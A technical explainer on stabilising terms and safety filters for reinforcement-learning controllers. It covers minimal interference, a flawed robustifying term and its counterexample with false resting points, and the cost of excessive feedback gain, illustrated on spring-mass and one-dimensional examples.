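# Adding stabilising terms and safety layers to learned controllers without disrupting learning

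## Learned controllers and the principle of minimal interference

A controller measures what a machine is doing and chooses what its motors, valves or heaters do next. Engineers traditionally derive controllers from equations. In reinforcement learning, a program finds one by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward or cost, and adjusts itself to increase reward or reduce cost over the long run. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) explains that the method suits tasks where the goal is obvious but the way to reach it is not. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee that the machine will settle down or stay out of danger. The program must also try unfamiliar actions to improve, so exploration conflicts with safety.

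Engineers respond by adding a correction to the learner's output, checking each action and changing the dangerous ones, or sharing control with an older controller that they trust. These measures all change the action the machine receives, and the learner learns from what the machine then does. They can therefore slow the learning, bias it, or limit how good the result can be. Minimal interference is the requirement that protective measures avoid these effects.

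### A spring, a motor and a feedback loop

A mass is attached to a spring, with some friction, and a motor can push it either way. The aim is to bring the mass to rest at the spring's natural length. The state x at any moment consists of the mass's displacement x₁ and velocity x₂. A controller reads the state many times a second and sets the push u accordingly. This creates a feedback loop, because each push changes the motion, which in turn determines the next push. The spring system and its controller together are called the closed loop.

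With a dot for the rate of change over time, the motion follows

ẋ₁ = x₂
ẋ₂ = −x₁ − ½(1 − g²)x₂ + gu

where g is a constant between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the push acts. The term −x₁ is the pull of the spring and the middle term is friction. At g = 1 the friction vanishes and the motor has to supply all the damping. Osinenko, Yaremenko and Osokin (2021), in *A note on stabilizing reinforcement learning*, use a slightly more general version of this system as a test case. The friction has its odd form so that the best controller comes out as a simple formula.

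The spring fits the control-affine model, ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. Here f(x) describes how the system moves without a push, and g(x) describes how the push u changes that motion. This effect may depend on the state x. "Affine" means that u appears only multiplied by g(x), never squared or inside another function. Much of the theory assumes this form because a limit on how fast the system may approach danger then becomes a linear limit on u.

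A policy, also called an actor, is the learned function π that maps the state to an action. To rank policies, the designer chooses a running cost. For the spring this is x₂² + u², which penalises speed and effort. The value function V(x) is the total future cost from state x under the best policy. For the spring, V(x) = x₁² + x₂², and the best policy is π*(x) = −gx₂, which pushes against the motion as a shock absorber does.

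In a real task nobody knows V. The learning program therefore trains a second function, the critic, to estimate it, and uses the critic to improve the policy. Where the critic predicts that a slightly harder push would lower the future cost, the program shifts the policy towards a harder push. In the design that Osinenko and colleagues examine, the critic and the actor are small neural networks, which are functions with numerical weights that training adjusts.

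### Why the best policy is stable and a learned one may not be

A rest point is asymptotically stable if the closed loop, started near it, stays near it and eventually converges to it. One can prove this without solving the equations of motion by finding a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the rest point, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every motion. The function's contours surround the rest point, and the state stays nearby because it can cross them only inwards. If the function decreases all the way to zero, the state converges to the rest point.

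The value function is a natural candidate. For the spring, the chain rule gives

V̇ = 2x₁ẋ₁ + 2x₂ẋ₂ = −(1 − g²)x₂² + 2gx₂u

and putting in the best push, u = −gx₂, turns this into V̇ = −(1 + g²)x₂². That is exactly the running cost with a minus sign. It has to be, since V counts the cost still to come and so falls at the rate at which the system runs up cost. There is one wrinkle. The decrease pauses whenever the velocity is zero, as it is at the end of each swing. But the spring is then pulling on the mass and sets it moving again, so the only place where V can stay constant is the rest point itself.

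Now suppose that training has produced a policy π which is close to π* without matching it. For any control-affine system whose value function is smooth,

V̇ = −ρ*(x) + ∇V(x)ᵀg(x)(π(x) − π*(x))

where ρ* is the running cost under the best policy and ∇V collects the slopes of V. The last term can have either sign. Osinenko and colleagues trace the error π − π* to two sources: weights that training has not yet brought to their ideal values, and a remainder that no choice of weights removes, because the network has a limited form.

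Even a small error in the policy can stop the intended rest point from being stable. If g = 1 and the policy always pushes 0.1 too hard, the loop looks calm, but the mass comes to rest at x₁ = 0.1 instead of the intended point. Near the intended rest point, ρ* shrinks with the square of the velocity while the error term shrinks only in proportion to it, so a fixed error always outweighs ρ* there. If the error is 1.5 times the velocity, the motor pushes in the direction of motion and the swings grow. A designer with a reliable bound on the error could check whether the decrease still holds. Osinenko and colleagues point out that no such bound is generally available in online learning, because nobody knows beforehand how well the chosen network can approximate the best policy.

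### Four ways to change the action

The policy π outputs the proposed action a = π(x), and the system receives the executed action u. The correction is c = u − a.

The most direct remedy for approximation error is to add a feedback term to whatever the policy proposes:

u = a + r(x)

This is a robustifying term, and its purpose is to outweigh the effects of the error. Osinenko and colleagues examine a 2015 design by Vamvoudakis, Miranda and Hespanha, in which r(x) = −K‖x‖²/(A + ‖x‖²). Here ‖x‖ is the distance from the rest point, A is a positive constant and K is the gain, which sets the strength of the term. The term is almost zero near rest and levels off at −K far away. (The stability proof offered for it contains an error.)

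The other remedies draw on a notion of safety. Suppose there is a wall the mass must not hit. A mass close to the wall and moving fast will hit it whatever the motor does, so the safe set contains only states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. A safe action keeps the state inside that set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre water tank. Up to 2 litres a second flow in through a valve that, once open, has to stay open for at least three seconds. The paper's safety mechanism, called a shield, prevents the valve from being opened when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

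A safety filter checks each proposed action and changes it if it would take the system out of the safe set. With S(x) for the set of safe actions in state x, the filter can use projection, which picks the safe action nearest to the proposal:

u = the v in S(x) that minimises ‖v − a‖

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a common version of this for control-affine systems, which leaves an admissible command alone and otherwise modifies it as little as possible. Replacement is cruder. With b(x) for the action of a backup controller, usually a cautious one,

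u = a if a is in S(x), otherwise u = b(x)

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that designers sometimes substitute a random safe action instead. Finally, the policy and the backup controller can share control:

u = (1 − λ(x))a + λ(x)b(x)

The blending weight λ, between 0 and 1, is the backup controller's share. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), λ is zero well inside the safe set and rises to 1 at its edge.

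Writing each of these as u = a + c makes them easy to compare. In one example state of the spring, any push up to 2 is safe, the backup controller commands −1, the added term is −0.5 and the blending weight is 0.25.

| Intervention | Correction c | Executed push if a = 3 | Executed push if a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a term | r(x) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Project | nearest safe action − a | 2 | 2 |
| Replace | b(x) − a if a is unsafe, otherwise 0 | −1 | −1 |
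| Blend | λ(x)(b(x) − a) | 2 | 2.75 |

The added term does not depend on the proposal and leaves both pushes above the safe limit, so it aids stability but does not filter actions. Blending puts one push at the limit and the other above it, so Cao and colleagues include a hard trigger that sets the weight to 1 as soon as a monitor detects an imminent violation. A designer can also restrict the policy's choices in advance, which Krasowski and colleagues call action masking. If the list of actions is finite, the policy then proposes only safe ones and no correction is needed.

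### What "minimal interference" can mean

Osinenko and colleagues raise the principle of minimal interference when discussing the gain K. A designer who has to allow for several pessimistic bounds may end up with a large K, and the added term then competes with the policy. They write that this could undermine a key principle of safe reinforcement learning, that stability and safety measures "should not interfere with the actor's learning". Even with a correct stability proof, the designer would still have to account for the term's effect on learning.

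They do not define a measure of interference. Taken literally, the principle would forbid any correction during training, because every correction changes the training data. In practice, its requirements depend on which effect of a correction counts as interference, and at least three appear in the literature.

Minimal interference can mean that the correction itself should be rare or small. Alshiekh and colleagues used the phrase in this sense in 2017 for a shield that "restricts the agent as rarely as possible". They prove that for every action the shield blocks, there is some environment, consistent with the designer's model, in which allowing the action would risk a violation whatever the learner did afterwards. The shield is therefore minimal relative to the model, and a coarser model means more blocking. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes two extremes, a shield that always overwrites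 the learner with a correct policy, which is correct but highly interfering, and a fully transparent shield, which never interferes and protects nothing. An ideal shield would be correct and intervene only where every other correct shield would too. *Follow the STARs* (2025) splits "rare or small" further, into the shift in the histories that the system produces and the expected cost of the changed actions, which it treats as independent.

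Corrections can also weaken the learning signal. In the usual actor-critic scheme, the policy update multiplies two slopes: how the critic's prediction changes with the executed action, and how the executed action changes with the policy's weights. A correction acts on the second slope. In the table, raising the proposal from 3 to 4 raises the executed push by 1 under the added term, by 0.75 under blending, and not at all under projection or replacement. A slope of zero gives no direction for improving the policy. The designer can instead treat the filter as part of the environment and train the critic on proposals, but proposals of 3 and 4 then have identical consequences, so the critic has no basis for distinguishing them. Cao and colleagues expect this problem, called action aliasing, to bias the critic and slow convergence. Corrections also change which actions the learner observes. As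 Krasowski and colleagues describe, projection concentrates them on the boundary of the safe actions, and a fixed fallback concentrates them on a single action.

The last is the best performance attainable. This should be compared with the performance of the best policy that is always safe, since a filter exists to rule out unsafe policies. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that a perfect filter, one that intervenes only when it must, does not reduce performance by this standard. They also warn that an overly restrictive safe set can hurt performance. Real filters tend to be too restrictive. Krasowski and colleagues explain that a provable safety check overestimates the set of states the system might reach, so it never passes an unsafe action but may reject some safe ones.

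A measure can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. Projection makes the smallest correction that safety allows, but on the spring it turns proposals of 3 and 4 into the same action. Replacement acts only at the edge of the safe set, but it can still stall learning. Cao and colleagues tested it on a simulated cart-pole, a cart that has to balance a pole upright. The backup controller steered the cart towards position 0, while the policy had to learn to hold it at 0, 0.1 or 0.2 metres. With targets of 0.1 and 0.2 metres, the rate of overrides fell at first, then levelled off after roughly 20,000 steps, just as the critic's error rose sharply, and learning stalled. A blended controller kept learning at all three targets. Cao and colleagues attribute the critic's errors to the persistent overrides. The timing is consistent with this, but a policy that has stopped improving would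 also keep triggering overrides, so the influence probably runs both ways.

Blending with a fixed weight, by contrast, lets the learning signal through everywhere but can put safe actions out of reach. Suppose λ is ½ everywhere and the motor's range is −4 to 4. Different proposals always lead to different pushes, so the learning signal reaches the policy at half strength and without gaps. But where the backup controller commands −1, the largest push the policy can produce is 1.5, so it can never learn to produce a push of 2, even if that push is safe and the task requires it.

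Frequent corrections need not reduce performance. Alshiekh and colleagues consider a shield that replaces an unsafe action with a safe one and credits the resulting reward to the action the learner proposed. If the best safe push on the spring is 2, a projecting filter applies 2 whether the learner proposes 2, 3 or 4. All three proposals earn the same reward, so training does not favour the safe one. The trained policy may keep proposing 4, and the mass will still move as it should because the filter corrects the push each time. This becomes a problem if somebody removes the filter after training, since the policy has never learned to work without it.

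## Checking that the added term pushes the right way

An added term can help only if it pushes the system towards rest. Engineers first used robustifying terms in adaptive control, where the design fixes the direction of the push. The actor-critic of Vamvoudakis, Miranda and Hespanha uses a similar term, but its design does not fix the direction, so its stability proof fails.

### The adaptive-control original

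An adaptive controller adjusts a model of the machine while the machine runs. In the simplest case there is a single state x, which should go to zero:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

The designer does not know f or g, but assumes that each is a weighted sum of known functions: f(x) = wᵀφ(x) and g(x) = vᵀψ(x). Here φ and ψ list the known functions, and w and v hold the unknown weights. The controller keeps running estimates ŵ and v̂, computes f̂ and ĝ from them, and applies

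u = (−Kx − f̂(x)) / ĝ(x)

With perfect estimates, f̂ cancels f, the division cancels g, and the state decays as ẋ = −Kx. With imperfect estimates, write w̃ = w − ŵ and ṽ = v − v̂ for the errors. Substituting the control into the equation of motion gives

ẋ = −Kx + w̃ᵀφ(x) + ṽᵀψ(x)u

The last two terms could push either way. To deal with them, the designer chooses a Lyapunov function that counts the weight errors as well as the state,

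L = ½x² + ‖w̃‖²/(2α) + ‖ṽ‖²/(2β)

where α and β are learning rates, and updates the estimates by

dŵ/dt = αxφ(x)
dv̂/dt = βxψ(x)u

When we differentiate L, the state part contributes xw̃ᵀφ + xṽᵀψu, and the weight part contributes the same two terms with minus signs. These terms cancel for any values of the errors, leaving L̇ = −Kx².

In practice no weighted sum matches f and g exactly. Suppose an error δ remains in the equation for ẋ, and the designer knows a bound δ̄ on its size. Adding −δ̄ sgn(x) to the numerator of the control, where sgn(x) is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x, contributes −δ̄|x| to L̇. The error contributes at most δ̄|x|, so L̇ ≤ −Kx² and the state goes to zero. The estimates stay bounded, but they need not approach the true weights.

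The argument depends on the bound δ̄ and on ĝ staying away from zero. The controller divides by ĝ, so the push grows without limit as ĝ approaches zero. If g is positive and ĝ is negative, the feedback −Kx/ĝ drives the state away from zero, and the estimate can reach the correct sign only by passing through zero. The designer therefore has to know the sign of g and a lower limit on its size, start the estimate on the correct side, and stop the update from crossing the limit.

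*Multilayer Neural-Net Robot Controller with Guaranteed Tracking Performance* (Lewis, Yesildirek and Liu, 1996) uses a robustifying term in a controller that makes a robot arm follow a planned path. The controller combines the errors in position and velocity into one vector e, and a neural network estimates the forces that the arm needs. The controller adds ordinary feedback on e to this estimate, along with a robustifying term that multiplies e by a factor that grows with the size of the network's weights. The Lyapunov function contains ½eᵀMe, where M describes the arm's inertia, so the robustifying term contributes minus the factor times ‖e‖² to the function's time derivative, which is never positive.

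A companion paper, *Neural-Net Robot Controller* (1995), explains why ordinary backpropagation was not enough. This standard method for adjusting a network's weights can make them grow without bound when it runs live in a feedback loop. This can happen if the network cannot reproduce the required function exactly, if unknown disturbances act on the arm, or if the arm has more than one link. Corrected update rules and the robustifying signal together guarantee bounded weights and good tracking.

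### The sign test

In both of these designs the term multiplies the error that it has to reduce, so the push reverses when the error does. For a general control-affine system, the requirement comes from the Lyapunov function. With a correction c added to the policy, u = π(x) + c, and

V̇ = ∇Vᵀ(f + gπ) + ∇Vᵀg c

The first part is the rate at which V would change without the correction. The second part is all that the correction contributes at that moment. So the correction helps, or at least does no harm, only where

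∇Vᵀg c ≤ 0

The vector gᵀ∇V has one entry per motor, giving the rise in V per unit of push from that motor. For the spring, it is 2gx₂, so a correction passes the test if it opposes the velocity.

A correction that passes the test in every state preserves any decrease of V that the policy already achieved. If it fails in some states, the loop may still be stable, because the first part of V̇ may be negative enough to outweigh the increase from the correction. But in those states V gives no reason to expect the correction to help, and a larger correction will raise V̇ more.

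### A term with only one direction

Vamvoudakis, Miranda and Hespanha, in *Asymptotically-Stable Adaptive-Optimal Control Algorithm with Saturating Actuators and Relaxed Persistence of Excitation*, set out to prove more than earlier actor-critic controllers could. The usual guarantee was that the state would end up somewhere in a region around the target. They wanted it to converge to the target itself. In their design f and g are known and the actuators have a limited range. The critic learns from stored as well as current measurements, and both critic and actor keep updating as the system runs. For any number of motors, their robustifying term is

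r(x) = −K‖x‖²**1** / (A + ‖x‖²)

where **1** is a vector of ones, one for each motor. (They write B for the gain K.)

The strength of this push depends on the distance from the target, but its direction is the same in every state. Since the fraction is never negative, the sign test requires ∇Vᵀg**1** ≥ 0. Near the target, this condition usually fails for half of the states. If V is roughly quadratic there and the combined push **1** has an effect at the target, then ∇Vᵀg**1** takes opposite values at x and −x, so a term that helps at x hurts at −x. Changing its minus sign to a plus would only swap which states it helps and which it hurts.

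The proof uses a Lyapunov function made of V and the squared weight errors of the critic and the actor. After bounding the other contributions, Vamvoudakis and colleagues are left with positive constants that come from the approximation errors, and the added term has to cancel them. Write h(x) for K‖x‖²/(A + ‖x‖²) and M for their upper bound on the length of ∇V. For a single motor, the term's true contribution to the derivative is

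−∇Vᵀg h(x)

In their equation 45, they replace it with

−½M h(x)

This is always negative, and a large enough K makes it cancel the constants. The stated reason for the step is that A + ‖x‖² is positive, which determines the sign of h but not the sign of ∇Vᵀg.

The replacement is wrong even where ∇Vᵀg is positive, because it requires ∇Vᵀg to be at least ½M. The paper assumes that ‖g‖ is below ½, so the size of ∇Vᵀg is always less than ½M. A valid upper bound on the contribution is +½M h(x), which adds to the constants instead of cancelling them, and grows with K.

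The paper's two simulations, of a Van der Pol oscillator (a standard nonlinear test system) and a power plant, both converge. They don't show whether the added term helped, because the paper gives no values for A or K and doesn't compare the controller with one without the term. The test fails for the oscillator. Without actuator limits, its value function is V = x₁² + x₂², and g = (0, x₁), so ∇Vᵀg = 2x₁x₂. The added push therefore raises V wherever x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs, which is half of the plane.

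### The counterexample and its false resting point

Osinenko, Yaremenko and Osokin identified the faulty step. The first version of their note, *A comment on stabilizing reinforcement learning* (2021), is addressed to this one design. Their counterexample is the spring with g = 1 and A = 1, where the best policy is −x₂ and V = x₁² + x₂². They give the controller the best policy exactly, so there is no approximation error to outweigh. With the added term,

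V̇ = −2x₂² − 2Kx₂‖x‖²/(1 + ‖x‖²)

When the mass moves right, x₂ is positive and the term adds to the damping. When it moves left, the term pushes it along. At the moment the mass passes through x₁ = 0,

V̇ = −2x₂²(x₂² + Kx₂ + 1)/(1 + x₂²)

and V rises wherever the bracket is negative. That happens between the two values

x₂ = (−K ± √(K² − 4))/2

which exist if K is greater than 2. For K = 3 they are −2.618 and −0.382. At x₂ = −1, for example, the policy pushes right with strength 1, the added term pushes left with strength 1.5, and V rises at a rate of 1. The note prints 0 as the upper end of the range, but the formula gives −0.382. For slower leftward motion V still falls.

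A rise in V over part of the state space does not yet show that the mass ends up in the wrong place. A further calculation, which is not in the note, shows that it can. Suppose that the mass is at rest. The policy then does nothing, the spring pulls with force −x₁, and the added term pushes with −Kx₁²/(1 + x₁²). These balance at x₁ = 0 and also wherever

x₁² + Kx₁ + 1 = 0

This is the same quadratic as before, with displacement as the variable. For K = 3 the loop has two extra resting points, at x₁ = −2.618 and x₁ = −0.382. At the first, the spring pulls right with a force of 2.618 and the added term pushes left with equal force.

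Whether the mass would stay at these points depends on whether small disturbances grow or decay, which they do as e^(λt). At −2.618, the rates satisfy λ² + λ + 0.745 = 0. Both solutions have negative real parts, so the mass spirals in and stays. At −0.382, the equation is λ² + λ − 0.745 = 0, which has one negative solution and one positive, about 0.5. This point is a saddle, so the mass can approach it along one line, but almost any disturbance sends it away.

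The intended resting point also remains stable against small disturbances, since the added term shrinks with the square of the distance from it. But the mass now returns to that point only from a small region. In a numerical integration of the equations, a mass released at rest at x₁ = 1 swings through the target and settles at −2.618. The best policy without the added term would have brought it to 0.

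A defender of the original theorem could point out that the counterexample breaks its assumptions. It has g = 1 where the paper requires ‖g‖ < ½, and its running cost x₂² + u² does not penalise displacement, whereas the paper requires a cost that is positive in every state except the target. These details do not rescue the term. Consider the one-dimensional system ẋ = 0.4u with running cost x² + u². Its value function is 2.5x² and its best policy is −x, so it meets both requirements. With the same added term, K = 3 and A = 1, the loop becomes

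ẋ = −0.4x(x² + 3x + 1)/(1 + x²)

Every run that starts below −0.382 now ends at −2.618. This example leaves out the actuator limits and holds the learned weights at their ideal values, which should make the controller's task easier.

The theorem also requires a minimum size for K. No constant K can meet this requirement at the target, where the term vanishes. Raising K to come closer to meeting it makes the false resting point worse. At K = 10, the false resting point lies at −9.9, and the saddle moves closer to the target, to −0.1.

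Vamvoudakis and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Two of them had used the term again before the criticism appeared. In *Optimal Adaptive Control for Weakly Coupled Nonlinear Systems*, García Carrillo, Vamvoudakis and Hespanha (2015) use three critics and four actors to control two loosely connected subsystems, and add a term to each actor. Each term is again a vector of ones multiplied by a factor that depends only on distance, so the objection about direction applies here too. They say a high enough gain brings the state arbitrarily close to the target, but on the spring a high gain can leave it far away.

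### Reversing the push with the slope of V

The sign test also shows how to choose a better direction. Take

c = −K gᵀ∇V

Then ∇Vᵀg c = −K‖gᵀ∇V‖², which is never positive. Each motor's added command has the opposite sign to that motor's effect on V, so it reverses whenever the effect does. On the spring with g = 1, c = −2Kx₂, which is extra damping. With K = 0.75, this term is as strong as the one-directional term when the mass passes x₁ = 0 at speed 1, so the two can be compared directly.

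| State (x₁, x₂) | Policy alone | Adding −3‖x‖²/(1 + ‖x‖²) | Adding −1.5x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | push −1, V̇ = −2 | push −2.5, V̇ = −5 | push −2.5, V̇ = −5 |
| (0, −1) | push 1, V̇ = −2 | push −0.5, V̇ = 1 | push 2.5, V̇ = −5 |
| (−2.618, 0) | no push, spring pulls the mass back | push −2.618, mass stays | no push, spring pulls the mass back |

The damping term creates no false resting points, because it vanishes whenever the mass is still.

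A correctly signed design was available before the faulty one. Jiang and Jiang (2013), in *Robust Adaptive Dynamic Programming for Optimal Nonlinear Control Design*, were concerned with machines that have a hidden, unmeasured part which disturbs the part that the controller can measure. Their method first learns a policy û from data and then scales it up:

u = (1 + ½qρ²)û

Here q is the weight on u² in the running cost, and ρ is a positive function that never decreases with distance from the target. For this type of cost, the method is meant to learn the policy −gᵀ∇V/(2q). If û matches that policy, the added term is −¼ρ²gᵀ∇V, which has the right sign in every state.

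Jiang and Jiang do not assume that û matches perfectly, but they need the combined error in the scaled policy to stay below a limit that shrinks to zero at the target. A policy that always pushes 0.1 too hard would break this condition near the target. So even when the added term has the correct sign, we still need to know something about the approximation error. Their procedure does help to minimise interference with learning, because the controller collects its data under an initial stabilising policy with added exploration noise and applies the scaled policy only after learning, so the extra push never enters the training data.

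### When only the critic's estimate is available

The safe direction depends on the true V, and a learning controller has only the critic's estimate V̂. If the designer uses c = −K gᵀ∇V̂, the contribution to the true V̇ is

−K(∇Vᵀg)(gᵀ∇V̂)

With one motor, this is the product of the true slope and the estimated slope. Wherever the two have opposite signs, the term pushes the wrong way.

A modest error in the critic can be enough. Suppose that on the spring with g = 1 the critic has learned

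V̂ = x₁² + x₂² − 0.4x₁x₂

The last piece should not be there. V̂ is still zero at the target and positive everywhere else, so it looks like a respectable Lyapunov function. The added term is now −K(2x₂ − 0.4x₁), and with the best policy the loop becomes

ẋ₂ = −(1 − 0.4K)x₁ − (1 + 2K)x₂

The term still damps the motion, but it also weakens the spring. Once K exceeds 2.5, the net force pushes the mass away from the target. With the true V, the loop would be stable at any positive K. An error of the opposite sign, +0.4x₁x₂, would stiffen the spring and leave the loop stable, even though the term would still fail the sign test in some states.

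The sign test does not reveal the problem when it uses V̂ in place of V. The designer built the added term from the same V̂, so the result is −K‖gᵀ∇V̂‖², which is never positive. Checking whether V̂ falls along the actual motion, including the effects of the spring and the policy, is more informative. In the example with K = 3, the mass at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.2 receives no added push, and V̂ rises there at a rate of 0.38. This check needs f and g, or measurements of the system's actual motion.

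An estimate can also have the correct sign but push too weakly to stabilise the system. *Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function* (Osinenko, 2026) gives the example ẋ = x + u, where the state grows without control. The critic is V̂ = θx², with an adjustable weight θ between 0.1 and 1, and the control is the negative of its slope, u = −2θx. This control always pushes the state towards zero. At θ = 0.75 the loop is ẋ = −0.5x and the state decays, but at θ = 0.1 it is ẋ = 0.8x and the state still grows.

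Osinenko uses the example to mark the limits of his own alternative to added terms. He takes the current critic as the Lyapunov function and adjusts its weights during the motion so that its value keeps falling. In the example

dV̂/dt = 0.16x² + x² dθ/dt at θ = 0.1

and θ is at its lower limit, so it can only stay put or increase. No permitted adjustment makes V̂ fall, even though θ = 0.75 would stabilise the system. His stability theorem therefore holds only for as long as a suitable adjustment exists, and it requires a known model. On a simulated cart-pole with a force limit of 12 newtons, the method stabilised the system from all 600 sampled starting states. It used less computing time than nonlinear model-predictive control, which plans ahead by simulating the system, but ran up a higher cost and took longer to settle.

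An earlier method from the same line of work needs no model. In *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)*, Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024) warn that robustifying terms may distort learning unless certain preconditions hold. Their agent accepts new critic weights only if the critic's value has dropped by at least a fixed amount since the last accepted update and lies between two bounds that grow with distance from the target. Otherwise, a known stabilising controller chooses the action. The stability proof relies on the minimum drop, which allows only finitely many accepted updates before the known controller takes over permanently. The guarantee therefore comes from the known controller and holds even if the critic is a poor estimate of V.

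A designer can also use the direction of V̇ during training without changing the executed action. *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that learns a Lyapunov function from stored data and adds its rate of change to the policy's training objective. The objective penalises actions that make the learned function rise. The added term has no effect when the function already falls by a set minimum amount, so it stops interfering with learning once the policy is stable by this measure. The method avoids the false resting points that adding a stabilising term to the action can create. But if the learned function is wrong about which actions are stabilising, the penalty steers the policy itself in the wrong direction.

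## Choosing the gain and counting its cost

A feedback term needs the right gain as well as the right direction. Stability proofs usually set the gain by adding up the worst case of every error in the loop, which can make it far higher than the machine needs. The excess gain increases control effort and changes what the policy learns.

### How worst-case bounds add up

The theorem of Vamvoudakis and colleagues shows how this happens, even if we overlook its sign error. Their equation 36 requires the added push to reach a strength P everywhere in the region where the controller operates. Rearranged, it reads

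K‖x‖² / (A + ‖x‖²) ≥ P

P = (1/M) [(1 + p/2)M² + p²(ū + ε)² + 8p²ū² + ε² + (k + 1)²η²/(8α)]

M is again the upper bound on the length of ∇V, and ū is the largest push the actuator can produce. The actor's output is a weighted sum of fixed functions, and p bounds their size. ε bounds the actor's approximation error, and η bounds the error that the critic's approximation leaves in the equation for V. The critic learns from k stored measurements at rate α.

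A designer can read ū off a data sheet, work out p from the chosen network, and choose k and α. But M, ε and η depend on the value function and the best policy, which nobody knows before training. The formula squares any safety margin on ε or η. It also squares k + 1, so storing more data for the critic raises the required gain. A larger α lowers the required gain, but Vamvoudakis and colleagues warn that large values can cause high-frequency oscillations and make the loop less tolerant of delay.

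Better networks would not bring P down very far. With no approximation error at all (ε = η = 0), the formula still leaves

P = (1 + p/2)M + 9p²ū²/M

The theorem also requires p to exceed about 1.13, which makes P at least 8.5ū for every possible M. The condition therefore requires a push more than eight times as strong as the actuator can deliver, even though the errors it is meant to outweigh are absent. In the paper's oscillator example, the actuator limit is 0.1 and the slope of the learned critic reaches about 5.8 at a distance of 1 from the target. If the operating region extends that far, P is more than 9.

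Raising K shrinks the neighbourhood where the condition fails but cannot eliminate it, because the added term vanishes at the target. The neighbourhood's radius is √(AP/(K − P)). With A = 1 and P = 0.5, the radius is 0.33 for K = 5 and 0.10 for K = 50. Ten times the gain therefore makes the radius about three times smaller, while far from the target the push approaches 50, a hundred times what the condition requires. Reducing A to 0.01 gives the same 0.10 radius with K = 1. But the push then rises from zero to half its full strength within 0.1 of the target, so it acts almost like a switch, which causes other problems.

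### What a strong term costs

A one-dimensional system is enough to put a price on excess gain. Let

ẋ = x + u

start from x = 1, with total cost ∫(x² + u²)dt. Under u = −kx the loop becomes ẋ = −(k − 1)x, which is stable if k is greater than 1, and the total cost is

(1 + k²) / (2(k − 1))

The minimum is at k = 1 + √2 = 2.414, where the cost also happens to be 2.414.

Now suppose the designer knows only that the system has the form ẋ = ax + u, with a no larger than 4, and wants the state to decay at a rate of at least 1 in the worst case. The designer therefore adds a term of −5x to the control input. The true value of a is 1, so this term is much stronger than necessary. The harm from this excess depends on how the policy responds.

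| Situation | Policy's gain | Total gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added term, best policy | 2.414 | 2.414 | 2.414 |
| Term added, policy unchanged | 2.414 | 7.414 | 4.36 |
| Term added, policy adapts but its gain cannot be negative | 0 | 5 | 3.25 |
| Term added, policy adapts freely | −2.586 | 2.414 | 2.414 |
| Term added, actor follows the critic's slope and ignores the term | 6.20 | 11.20 | 6.20 |

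If the policy doesn't change, the cost rises by 81%. If it can adapt but can't oppose the added term, its best output is zero, and the cost is still 35% above the minimum. A policy that adapts freely learns to output +2.586x, which cancels more than half of the added term and returns the cost to its minimum of 2.414.

The last row follows the actor-critic of Vamvoudakis and colleagues, without its actuator limits and with −5x as the added term. The critic estimates the cost of the executed action, which is 4.36 at first. The actor sets its own gain to match the critic's slope, ignoring the added term, so its gain rises from 2.414 to 4.36. The controller then adds −5x again, which brings the total gain to 9.36. The cost rises to 5.30, and the actor raises its gain further. The process settles at a cost of 6.20. Osinenko and colleagues point out the underlying flaw, which is that the critic's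 convergence proof treats an error in the optimality equation as zero. That is true only if the executed action is optimal, and a robustifying term generally moves the action away from the optimum. To find the lower-cost solution, the actor would have to subtract the added term from the action it aims for.

### The cancellation dilemma

Free adaptation restores the original cost but removes the extra stability margin. With the term added and the policy unchanged, the policy's gain could fall by 6.414 before the loop became unstable. After free adaptation it can fall by only 1.414, the same margin as without the term. A policy gain of −4.5 would leave a total gain of 0.5, and the state would grow despite the added term.

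A stabilising term can guarantee stability by itself only if the policy cannot cancel it, but such a term also limits what the policy can learn. This limit hurts performance only when the term's gain alone exceeds the best total gain, which is likely if the designer sizes the term from loose bounds. An added −1.5x, for example, would stabilise this system on its own, and the best policy would contribute another −0.914x.

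Robot experiments suggest that learned policies compensate for fixed feedback. Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, studied policies that output target positions, which a simple feedback controller turns into motor forces. One gain sets the controller's stiffness, or how strongly it pulls towards the target position, and another sets its damping. On each of seven simulated tasks, reinforcement learning found policies that succeeded at least 99% of the time at all four extreme combinations of gains, which span over two orders of magnitude. Bronars and colleagues also trained a policy that held its position stiffly with a soft controller, and one that gave way softly with a stiff controller. They re-tuned the training settings for each combination, including the scaling of the policy's output, so the compensation may depend partly on that tuning. Success rates also do not measure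 effort, so a policy could succeed but use more effort because of a bad gain.

Other designs prevent cancellation entirely. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) describes a learned correction that helps a frozen policy after a fault, such as a change in the machine's dynamics. The method suppresses any correction that opposes the frozen policy. This corresponds to the non-negative gain in the table, which lets the learned part strengthen the existing control but never weaken it, even where that control is too strong.

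### Limits that leave room to learn

Actuator limits change the dilemma. Suppose that the policy in the example can output at most 1 in either direction, while the added term is unlimited. The loop is ẋ = −4x + a, so the state ends up within 0.25 of the target whatever the policy does. Within 0.387 of the target, the policy can also apply the full cancellation of 2.586x. The added term therefore dominates far from the target and the policy has more freedom near it, but the state is now guaranteed only to stay near the target, not to converge to it.

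A limit on the motor itself is less helpful. If the motor and the policy's output are both limited to 2 in either direction, then at x = 0.8 or above the added term alone is a push of at least 4 to the left. The motor therefore pushes left at full strength even when the policy outputs 2 to the right. Every policy output has the same effect there, which is another case of action aliasing.

A more precise remedy is to limit the policy's output in proportion to the distance from the target. With |a| ≤ 3.5|x|, the total gain stays at or above 1.5, so every policy is stable. The best policy needs only 2.586|x| to cancel the excess gain, so the limit doesn't reduce the best achievable performance. But the designer has to choose a factor between 2.586 and 4, and needs to know the system fairly well to find that range.

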